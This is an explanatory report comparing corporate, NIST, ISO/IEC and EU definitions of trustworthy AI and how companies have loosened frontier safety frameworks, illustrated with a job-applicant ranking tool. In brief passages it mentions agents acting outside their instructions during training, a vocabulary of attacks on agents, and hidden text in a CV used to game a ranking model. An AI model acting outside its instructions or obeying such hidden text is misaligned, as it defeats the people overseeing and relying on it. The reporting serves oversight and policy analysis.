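No heading appears on all five lists. Some of the gaps are only differences in labelling. Salesforce, for example, covers bias under inclusiveness, and Google's 2018 objectives put explanations under accountability. Even so, a buyer who asks two vendors for "trustworthy AI" can get different sets of promises, and each vendor can truthfully claim to meet its own.

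The two consultancies, Deloitte and KPMG, have the longest lists, with seven and ten headings respectively. That fits their business, since clients might pay to have each one assessed. None of the five companies has a heading for redress, and the closest is Google's 2018 reference to appeal.

### Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

Single cases like these can't show how companies behave in general. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed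 on 75.6% of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). IBM scored 53.3%, Salesforce 50% and Apple 13.3%. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven companies, including IBM and Salesforce, scored zero on this commitment. The paper gives the average for it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.

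A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise, and in security it may have good reasons not to publish evidence. The scores can also overstate what companies did. The highest average, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of the 16 companies did not develop models that produce either and mostly got the points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through a partnership with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study cannot show whether the commitments changed any company's behaviour.

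The more basic problem is that the commitments were vague. Companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, for instance, but no one defined what that would take. The researchers had to invent their own test, which only Google and Inflection passed. The White House also set up no way to monitor the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and suggest that each company publish a report after six months.

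The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly. Foundation models are the large, general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

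Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the researchers replaced many indicators, made others stricter and assessed a different mix of companies. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the better performers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. Of the six developers that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two.

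The two studies rank companies very differently. OpenAI leads on the White House commitments but does poorly on transparency, and IBM does the reverse. Klyman and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both studies, so the difference probably comes from the choice of questions and, to a lesser extent, the dates. The commitments emphasise dangerous capabilities and security, while the index has many questions about data, computing power and use. Sustainability ratings diverge for similar reasons. A company can therefore quote whichever score is more favourable to it.

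IBM's score of 95 may partly reflect who its customers are. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can ask for documents before they sign a contract. Members of the public who use a chatbot don't have that leverage. However, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics.

### Safety frameworks that their authors weakened

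Developers of the most capable models also publish more specific frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards each capability would require. These frameworks should be easier to enforce than a list of qualities because they attach a consequence to a test result. But at least two leading developers have weakened theirs since the start of 2025.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. It would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025). The first change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI used to score a model's risk after safeguards and now classifies its capabilities before them. The rival clause is a clearer loosening,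 with conditions that OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to Astra, a model that had come close to the framework's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A company whose model nears such a threshold has learned something useful about its own rules, but it also has the strongest motive to relax them.

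Anthropic made the bigger change. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this commitment. It also changed protection against model theft by foreign states from a requirement for Anthropic's more capable models to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons.

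Anthropic (2026) defended the change by saying that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that it might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. It argued that defining those safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish a risk assessment every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as non-binding.

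Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The company did little to correct the impression that it was bound. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment nobody will keep. Still, they expect the change to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new disclosures. An outside reviewer has to examine a risk report only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic will mostly be assessing itself.

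Anthropic handled its revision better than Google did. It named what it was giving up and explained why. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, includes a dated list of changes. Critics could compare the versions line by line, but they had no more power than Google's critics to stop the change.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that had weakened earlier commitments and gradually reversed bans on military uses. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and is not a neutral judge, but the revisions it objects to are largely public. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

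Some of these voluntary documents have become models for law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic meets this requirement with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can keep revising its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily changing the document that California can enforce.

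## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) gives buyers a definition of trustworthy AI that no vendor can rewrite. Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as a resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, but it doesn't regulate AI companies.

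NIST began by inviting comments on what the framework should achieve. According to a timeline in Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST summarised the replies in October 2021 and published a concept paper that December. It released a first draft in March 2022 and a second in August. It took public comments on all three documents, held three workshops and published the final version on 26 January 2023.

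Companies could take part in developing the framework through the same channels as universities and campaign groups. Rolling Thunder Security, a security website, says over 240 organisations and individuals took part, but that number doesn't show whose comments changed the text. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* site makes the feedback public, so anyone can look up what each company asked for. There is no such record for Microsoft's Standard, which its employees wrote.

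When work began, before the consultation, NIST listed ten attributes that the framework should have, including being voluntary, "pro-innovation" and non-prescriptive. None of them changed. Commenters therefore had more chance to influence which qualities of trustworthy AI the framework listed than whether anyone had to meet them.

### The seven characteristics

NIST took several of its definitions from ISO and IEC, whose vocabulary differs from NIST's in places. The right-hand column shows how each characteristic applies to the tool that ranks job applicants.

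| Characteristic | Meaning | A question about the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence confirms that the system meets the needs of its intended use, and it keeps working under the expected conditions | Do the applicants it ranks highly turn out to be good at the job? |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Could a bad ranking put an unfit lorry driver on the road? |
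| Secure and resilient | Protections keep out unauthorised users, and the system copes with unexpected events or fails gracefully | Can an applicant reach the top by hiding text in a CV? |
| Accountable and transparent | People who interact with the system can get information about it and its outputs | Can applicants find out that software ranked them? |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works (explainability) and what an output means in context (interpretability) | How does the tool weigh experience, and why did this applicant come 40th? |
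| Privacy-enhanced | Safeguards protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for instance by limiting what others can learn about them | Can the tool infer an illness from a gap in a CV? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation addresses discrimination and other harmful bias | Does the tool shortlist men and women at similar rates, and can a blind applicant use the site? |

NIST calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness and shows them in its diagram as the base for the other characteristics. For example, if the ranking tool picked applicants by lottery, it would be useless for choosing staff, even though it would shortlist men and women at similar rates, need almost no personal data and be very easy to explain.

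Accountability and transparency appear in the same diagram as a vertical bar beside all the other characteristics. It is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, private or fair. Both characteristics apply to the organisation around the system as well as to the system itself. NIST never defines accountability. It begins its passage on the subject by stating that accountability "presupposes transparency", then mostly discusses transparency. The passage identifies no forum that can demand an explanation and no consequences for the actor, so it omits much of what Bovens meant by the word.

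NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias in its discussion of fairness. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society, statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative data, and human-cognitive bias affects how people read a system's output. All three can occur without any intent to discriminate. NIST also warns that a system with balanced results for different groups can still be unfair, for example if disabled people cannot use it. A toolkit that only compares selection rates would not detect this problem.

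The characteristics can conflict. For example, NIST says that techniques for protecting privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce. Suppose the ranking tool's test data include only 30 older women. Adding random noise to protect their identities could also hide that the tool misjudges them. NIST says that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. The organisation should make the choice openly and be able to justify it.

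NIST also says everyone involved has a "joint responsibility" to decide whether AI is appropriate for a task at all, which IBM's pillars don't cover. But if the vendor and the employer share that responsibility, a rejected applicant still doesn't know which of them to ask.

### From one subcategory to a file of evidence

The second half of the framework describes how organisations can put the characteristics into practice. It has the four functions that Microsoft borrowed (govern, map, measure and manage), which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern applies across the organisation and supports the other three. Map should provide enough information for an initial decision on whether to go ahead with a system, and the testing under measure continues after the system's release.

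The subcategory on fairness, MEASURE 2.11, is a single sentence. The organisation evaluates the fairness and bias issues that it identified under map, and documents the results. This is barely more specific than a principle, but other subcategories fill in some of the detail. A vendor could apply them to the ranking tool like this:

1. It records the tool's purpose, the people it might harm, and how likely and how serious each harm is (MAP 1.1 and 5.1).
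2. It writes down how much risk it will tolerate, such as a gap of six percentage points between men's and women's selection rates (MAP 1.5).
3. It documents its test data, metrics and tools (MEASURE 2.1).
4. It runs the test and records that the tool shortlisted 20% of men and 15% of women (MEASURE 2.11).
5. If the gap is a high priority, it plans a response, which can be to reduce the risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it (MANAGE 1.3).
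6. It documents the risk that remains for buyers and end users (MANAGE 1.4).

An auditor could learn a lot from the resulting file. But the vendor sets its own limit, as Microsoft's teams do. The vendor could even document a failure, accept it and still have followed the framework.

Microsoft's 2022 fairness goal is stricter in its detail, but NIST's framework goes further elsewhere. MEASURE 1.3 calls for independent assessors, or at least internal experts who did not build the system. MEASURE 3.3 gives affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes. None of the five vendor lists has a heading for this. The last step above helps applicants less, because NIST treats people as "affected individuals" rather than end users if a system merely ranks them.

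### No thresholds, certificates or penalties

NIST states that the framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, and it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. It has a reasonable argument for this, since the framework covers every use of AI and an error rate that is harmless in a film recommendation could be fatal in a cancer test. NIST also writes that the actions are not a checklist and that organisations may select from the subcategories.

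The framework comes closest to setting a limit in a passage on unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already happening. In such cases, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. The organisation itself decides whether a risk is unacceptable.

*Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, objects that companies are free to ignore the framework and that NIST never specifies an acceptable level of risk. It credits NIST with introducing a common language, but concludes that the framework should not replace binding regulation. NIST would probably agree, since it wrote in 2023 that using the framework alone would not "provide the appropriate incentives" and left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future research.

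The framework has no certification scheme or penalties, so any legal force has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract or a state law that rewards companies for following it.

This makes "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" an easy claim to make. A company can choose the subcategories it already meets, set tolerances that its products already satisfy, and describe itself as aligned without lying. The paperwork is easy to produce too. The *NIST AI RMF Checklist Generator*, a free web page from the consultancy DSE, lets users tick off progress under the four functions and export the result as a spreadsheet. It may well help a team that is just starting, but the spreadsheet is a poor signal in Spence's sense.

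A vendor can also pay an outside firm for an attestation, a statement that the firm has compared the vendor's practices with the framework and found them aligned. This is stronger evidence than a self-declaration if the firm inspected test data and questioned staff. But the framework gives assessors no pass mark and has no system for accrediting them, so the firm must choose its own criteria or agree on them with the vendor paying it. One attestation might rest on a review of written policies and another on repeated tests of the product. To learn anything about the ranking tool from an attestation, a buyer needs to see which subcategories the firm examined, what tolerances it applied and what evidence it saw.

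### A vocabulary that no seller owns

The framework is more useful as a common reference. It is free, and anyone can compare two vendors' documents against the same numbered list. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) compared the list with the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. It matched the promise to report publicly on models to six subcategories, but found none that covered the promise to guard against cyberattacks and insider threats, which fitted better under NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework. The mapping made the commitments easier to interpret and exposed a gap in the AI framework.

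Others have built on NIST's work without needing its permission. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) offers more detailed guidance for developers of general-purpose models, like the profiles that adapt the Cybersecurity Framework to particular industries. DSE's longer guide for financial firms, *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), links each of the seven characteristics to something supervisors already care about, such as discrimination in lending. DSE also acknowledges that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule. DSE is a consultancy with services to sell, but readers can check its summary against the original. Vendors that dislike any of these comparisons cannot change the definitions.

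### The owner changes the definition

The US government can change the framework. In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for NIST to revise it to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan's stated aim was to protect free speech and ensure that the AI the government buys reflects truth rather than "social engineering agendas". NIST confirms in a notice on its *Executive Summary* page that it received this task.

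The 2023 text doesn't mention misinformation or climate change. The clearest target for removal is GOVERN 3, a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, followed by MAP 1.2, on demographic diversity among the people who assess a system's context. If NIST interprets "climate change" broadly, it might also cut MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact. The fairness test in MEASURE 2.11 could remain unchanged, but it depends on someone having identified the right groups to test, and NIST argued in 2023 that diverse teams notice problems others miss.

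An elected government has more right to change public guidance than Google had to change its principles on its own initiative, and this government announced its intention in advance. NIST has also promised to number each version and publish a table of changes. But NIST had planned a formal review with outside input by 2028, and the instruction to remove these subjects came from the White House rather than from that review. Contracts that require alignment with "the NIST framework" without specifying a version could end up requiring something the parties did not intend.

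In late 2026 the revision was still unfinished, and NIST continued to offer version 1.0 for download, describing it as "being revised". *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that in January 2025 the new US administration rescinded the 2023 executive order that had promoted the framework, but that the framework remained in force as voluntary guidance.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. NIST renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence* within a day, but the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion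 among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using "AI".

The new name could affect what the framework covers. The 2023 definition includes any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, so a tool that ranks applicants clearly qualifies. AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. If NIST uses the new term in the revised framework without keeping a broad definition, the vendor of a simple ranking tool could argue that the framework no longer covers the tool.

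### New work on agents and testing

NIST has kept the main text the same but has published a good deal of supplementary material. A July 2024 companion profile on generative AI covers twelve risks and suggests more than 200 actions. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

Much of the latest work concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision:

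- **Identity:** Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued a NIST series on how to identify agents and control what they have permission to do.
- **Incidents:** NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for when agents act outside their instructions during training or testing.
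- **Attacks:** NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Its list of future work includes clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users when something goes wrong. The 2023 framework made those groups jointly responsible but left the division of work unsettled.

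NIST is also doing more to help outsiders test and compare systems. In July 2026 it launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). The same month it released draft templates for public documents about models and datasets. MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026) describes the templates as a way to make such documents comparable. In November NIST invited comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much a model improves what people can do (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

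If vendors adopt the templates, buyers will have more concrete information to compare than claims of alignment with the framework. But a document about a model still won't show how an employer uses the model to rank applicants, or how large a gap between men and women the employer will accept.

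## ISO/IEC vocabulary and the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

NIST's framework has no certificate, but companies can get one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The vocabulary TS 5723 (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way".

The definition does not establish whose expectations take priority when they differ. An employer expects a tool that ranks job applicants to be fast and cheap, while an applicant expects it to be fair. ISO/IEC 42001, which India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), uses the similar term "interested party" for anyone whom a decision affects, or who believes it does. The term clearly covers a rejected applicant, but the company seeking the certificate decides which interested parties are relevant and which of their requirements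 it will address.

In TS 5723, "verifiable" includes being measurable and demonstrable with objective evidence, so a vendor's sincere belief that its tool is fair is not enough. But verification has a narrow meaning in these documents. Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for people who write AI standards, quotes a note from a related vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, that verification "only provides assurance that a product conforms to its specification". If the vendor's specification allows a gap of six percentage points between men's and women's selection rates, a tool with a gap of five passes, regardless of what the applicants expected.

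The definition first appeared in TR 24028, a 2020 report on trustworthiness in AI, with 12 example characteristics such as reliability, privacy and safety. TS 5723 repeats all 12 and adds accuracy, controllability and robustness. Neither list includes fairness or explainability, which NIST does include, but both lists are only examples, and the 2020 report separately discusses reducing bias and explaining outputs. A bigger limitation is that the report leaves levels of trustworthiness out of its scope (Bureau of Indian Standards, *IS/ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020*, 2022), so it gives no guidance on how much of each quality is enough.

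The definitions of accountability differ more. In the 2020 report, it means that someone can trace an action to a single person or system, which a good log file makes possible. TS 5723 keeps that meaning for systems, but for governance it adds a duty to account for one's activities, accept responsibility and disclose the results. The ISO/IEC 22989 definition is closest to Bovens's because it makes one party accountable to another according to particular criteria. None of the three definitions includes consequences.

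### How countries agree on a standard

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, which send experts to technical committees. Subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists SC 42's seven working groups, including one on trustworthiness and two shared with other committees. A project begins as an approved work item and goes through several drafts while the experts look for consensus. Each national body then casts one vote. The final ballot on 42001 ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, and ISO and IEC published the standard before the end of the year (ISO/IEC, 2023).

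Most readers have to pay for ISO/IEC's documents, while NIST's framework is free. The list price is 196 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020), 159 for the 31-page ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), which sets the rules for certifiers, and 43 for the nine-page vocabulary. A large vendor will hardly notice these prices, but they could put off a job applicant who wants to know what a certificate means.

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about how well the ISO/IEC standards process suits advanced AI. The researchers included people who use standards and people at rival institutions, because those who write standards have an interest in defending them. The interviewees credited ISO and IEC with a strong reputation, robust procedures and broad membership. Their joint AI committee, SC 42, has 45 participating countries and 25 observers,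 and one interviewee called AI the most diverse standards work they had been involved in.

Membership does not guarantee influence. Interviewees thought that civil society groups, smaller companies and countries in the Global South were underrepresented. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to work on standards 80 hours a week, while civil society representatives struggle to find five hours. Some said multinationals place experts on several national committees, which lets one company influence several votes. Other AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent.

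The interviewees also doubted that technical committees should settle questions of value. One of SC 42's reports treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. Even a precise international threshold might be unusable in some countries because national laws differ. Under a US rule of thumb, a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the most favoured group's, the same limit as in IBM's demonstration. One interviewee said that British equality law would make it illegal to deploy a standard built on this rule.

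A standard also takes 18 to 36 months to develop, and including more people can slow it further when newcomers reopen questions that others had almost settled. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and IEC should concentrate on well-established management practices and leave the latest tests to faster bodies, such as government AI safety institutes. Their evidence consists of opinions gathered in interviews, and their case study was limited to fairness in large language models. But they could not easily have relied on documents instead, since there is little public information on who proposed or drafted a standard. NIST, by contrast, publishes the comments it receives.

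### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so both the vendor of a ranking tool and an employer that buys it could seek a certificate. Top management must adopt an AI policy that commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and continuing to improve. It must also make someone responsible for conforming to the standard and reporting on performance.

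The company then sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It assesses the possible consequences of each risk for itself, for individuals and for society, using a process designed to give consistent results when repeated. In a separate impact assessment, it examines how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people, and it must take the results into account in its risk assessment. It can share the results with interested parties "where appropriate", but doesn't have to publish them.

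The guidance on impact assessments closely resembles Microsoft's 2022 Standard. The guidance covers effects on people's legal position or life opportunities, on their physical or psychological well-being, and on human rights, which are almost exactly Microsoft's three criteria for a Sensitive Use. The guidance on testing also lets a company record "acceptable factors" that explain why a system missed its performance target, much as Microsoft's fairness goal allows "justifiable factors". Microsoft says it was a key contributor to 42001, so its rules may have been a source, or both documents may draw on an earlier one. Too little information about the drafting is public for an outsider to tell.

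In the later steps, the company checks whether its management system works. It runs internal audits at planned intervals with impartial auditors, and top management reviews the results. If something fails to meet a requirement, the company must correct it, deal with the consequences, consider whether to remove the cause, and check that any action was effective. A company that wants a certificate can't skip these steps, whereas under NIST's framework it may choose which subcategories to use.

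### Choosing the scope and the controls

The company decides what its management system covers. A vendor with ten products could include all ten or only the ranking tool. If it includes only one division, "top management" means the people who run that division, so the company's chief executive may have no part in the process.

The next choice concerns controls, the measures that keep a risk in check. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them, from documenting the data a system uses to planning how to tell users about incidents. The company decides which controls it needs, compares them with the annex to make sure that it hasn't missed any, and adds its own if necessary. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, with a reason for each inclusion or exclusion. The ranking tool's vendor might include these entries:

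| Control | Decision | Vendor's reason or record |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.4: assess effects on individuals | Include | The tool affects job prospects, including those of groups such as older women |
| A.6.2.4: define tests and criteria | Include | Men's and women's selection rates may differ by up to six percentage points |
| A.7.5: record where data came from | Include | The tool learned from past hiring decisions |
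| A.8.3: let interested parties report harm | Include | The vendor's website has a form for applicants |
| A.10.3: check suppliers | Exclude | The vendor builds its own model and buys no data or AI services |

The vendor chose the six-point limit itself, since the standard doesn't specify a number. The annex also comes with detailed guidance on each control, but companies don't have to justify ignoring parts of that guidance.

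Two controls could help a rejected applicant. A.8.3 gives her a way to report that the tool has harmed her, although the control itself doesn't require a reply or an appeal. A.10.2 requires the vendor to make sure that it, its customers and its suppliers have divided up their responsibilities. This goes further than NIST's "joint responsibility", which doesn't require anyone to decide who does what. But if the vendor and employer divide their responsibilities in a contract the applicant never sees, it won't help her much.

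Management must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept the risks that remain. The standard also requires the company to make its list of necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which gives the company some discretion to refuse.

### Certifiers, accreditors and auditors

A certifier, such as BSI or LRQA, audits the company in two stages. According to LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, the first stage includes a review of the policy, objectives and scope, and ends with a report that grades any problems by severity. The company can deal with these problems before the second stage, when the auditors check that the company works as its documents describe. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI qualifications, certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate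 or reduce its scope.

Accreditors check certifiers. UKAS, the British accreditor, does this partly by watching certifiers at work, and has carried out such assessments for 42001 in the UK, the US, China and India. BSI was the first certifier to complete the UKAS process for 42001, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). By March 2026, BSI also had American and Dutch accreditation for 42001 (BSI, 2026). Outsiders have a small role in the US, where ANAB, the national accreditor, publishes the names of applicants and responds to any comments it receives within 30 days. Certificates from unaccredited certifiers lack this check, and some software audit reports are already in dispute.

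ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in July 2025, sets out what certifiers must do when they audit against ISO/IEC 42001. Each auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, plus 24 hours of training and a record of auditing other management systems. One year of AI-related experience is not long, but the audit team as a whole must have the expertise to cover the client's systems. The team must also be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed people to the part of the management system that failed.

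Since the client pays the certifier, ISO/IEC 42006 also includes rules meant to limit conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise the same client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not conduct the client's internal audits or outsource certification work. Before the audit, the certifier asks what the client cannot show, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors can't audit adequately without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access.

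Some companies were certified before these rules existed. Microsoft's first certificates, for example, date from early 2025. The general rules for certifiers already applied then, so early certification doesn't mean the audits were poor. Accreditors have since moved to the new text. Canada's accreditor approved its first certifier against a draft of 42006 and then began switching it to the final version, according to the IAF (2025), an international association of accreditors. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists 42006 among its requirements, and India's accreditor has added the standard's requirements to the checklist in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

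Quinn (2025) reported that BSI promoted 42006 as a way to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked auditors. The concern is reasonable, but BSI, the UK's national standards body, also has a commercial interest in it because another part of the group sells certification.

### A certificate for the company, not the model

Auditors visiting the ranking tool's vendor can check that it named the groups at risk, set a limit, ran the test and kept the result, but they don't have to decide whether a gap of five percentage points is fair. If the vendor's limit were three points, the tool would fail the vendor's own test, but the vendor could still get its certificate by showing that it had followed its procedure for dealing with the failure. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that 42001 and similar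 frameworks typically don't prescribe a common set of measurements.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a buyer knows which document to ask for.

Company announcements can be less precise. The software company Genesys' page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* describes certification as demonstrating that the company applies the standard's controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". That sentence doesn't name a product, so a customer could easily read it as covering everything Genesys sells. Microsoft's list of certified services is clearer because a customer can see whether a particular service is on it. Even for a listed service, certification doesn't mean that an external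 auditor has vouched for its answers.

There is still a good argument for auditing processes, because a developer may update a model many times a year and a test of one version may not hold for the next. Several experts told Roberts and Ziosi that a certificate for a language model could soon lose its value, and that certifying the organisation might be better. Checking whether a vendor put 30 systems through the same procedure also takes auditors far less time than testing them all. Many failures begin with something a process audit should detect, such as a skipped test or an unread complaint.

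But the argument only works if following the procedure tends to produce better systems. A buyer who cares about unequal selection rates still needs the test results, so 42006 lets certifiers use the certificate as one part of a wider scheme that also assesses products. Slovenia's standards institute, SIST (2026), has published 42001 as a European standard, but the European Commission has found that it does not meet the AI Act's more specific requirements for quality management in Article 17.

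A vendor that ignores its own procedures mainly risks losing its certificate, and with it any customers who insist on one. The certifier must have insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover, but 42006 states that this is not product liability. A rejected applicant could complain to the certifier, which might investigate the vendor's procedures but can't change her ranking or award her compensation.

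### Counting certificates

No reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates has emerged. The usual source is ISO's annual survey, but 42001 is not among the 16 standards covered in GlobalSTD's report of the results, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). That report lists 676,232 certificates for ISO 14001, on environmental management, and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described 42001 as an exception among international AI standards because companies had begun to use it. Certifiers evidently expect demand to grow, since seven were close to UKAS accreditation in 2025 and 12 more were in progress.

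The official figures are hard to compare over time because, according to the consultancy Mesopartner, important certifiers take part in the survey in some years and not in others. The survey shows certificates for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, rising by 76% in one year, from 837,978 to 1,474,118. It is hard to believe that so many companies adopted the standard in 12 months.

A reliable count would not show whether certification improves anything. As in Spence's model, careful vendors can get the certificate more cheaply, so certified vendors might have fairer tools than others even if the audits changed nothing. To isolate the effect of certification, researchers would need to compare similar vendors before and after some of them were certified. They would also need a measure of harm that the vendors did not choose, such as the gap in selection rates.

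## The European Union: from ethics guidelines to a harmonised standard

The EU's definition of trustworthy AI began as advice and has since become partly law. The Commission's expert group presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a draft received more than 500 comments. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness is both technical and social, because a system that works in the laboratory can still do harm where people use it.

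The guidelines turn this into seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Most resemble headings on the vendor lists, but several go further. Transparency extends to a company's business model. Well-being covers future generations and other living beings. Accountability includes auditable systems and accessible redress, which none of the five vendors had as a heading.

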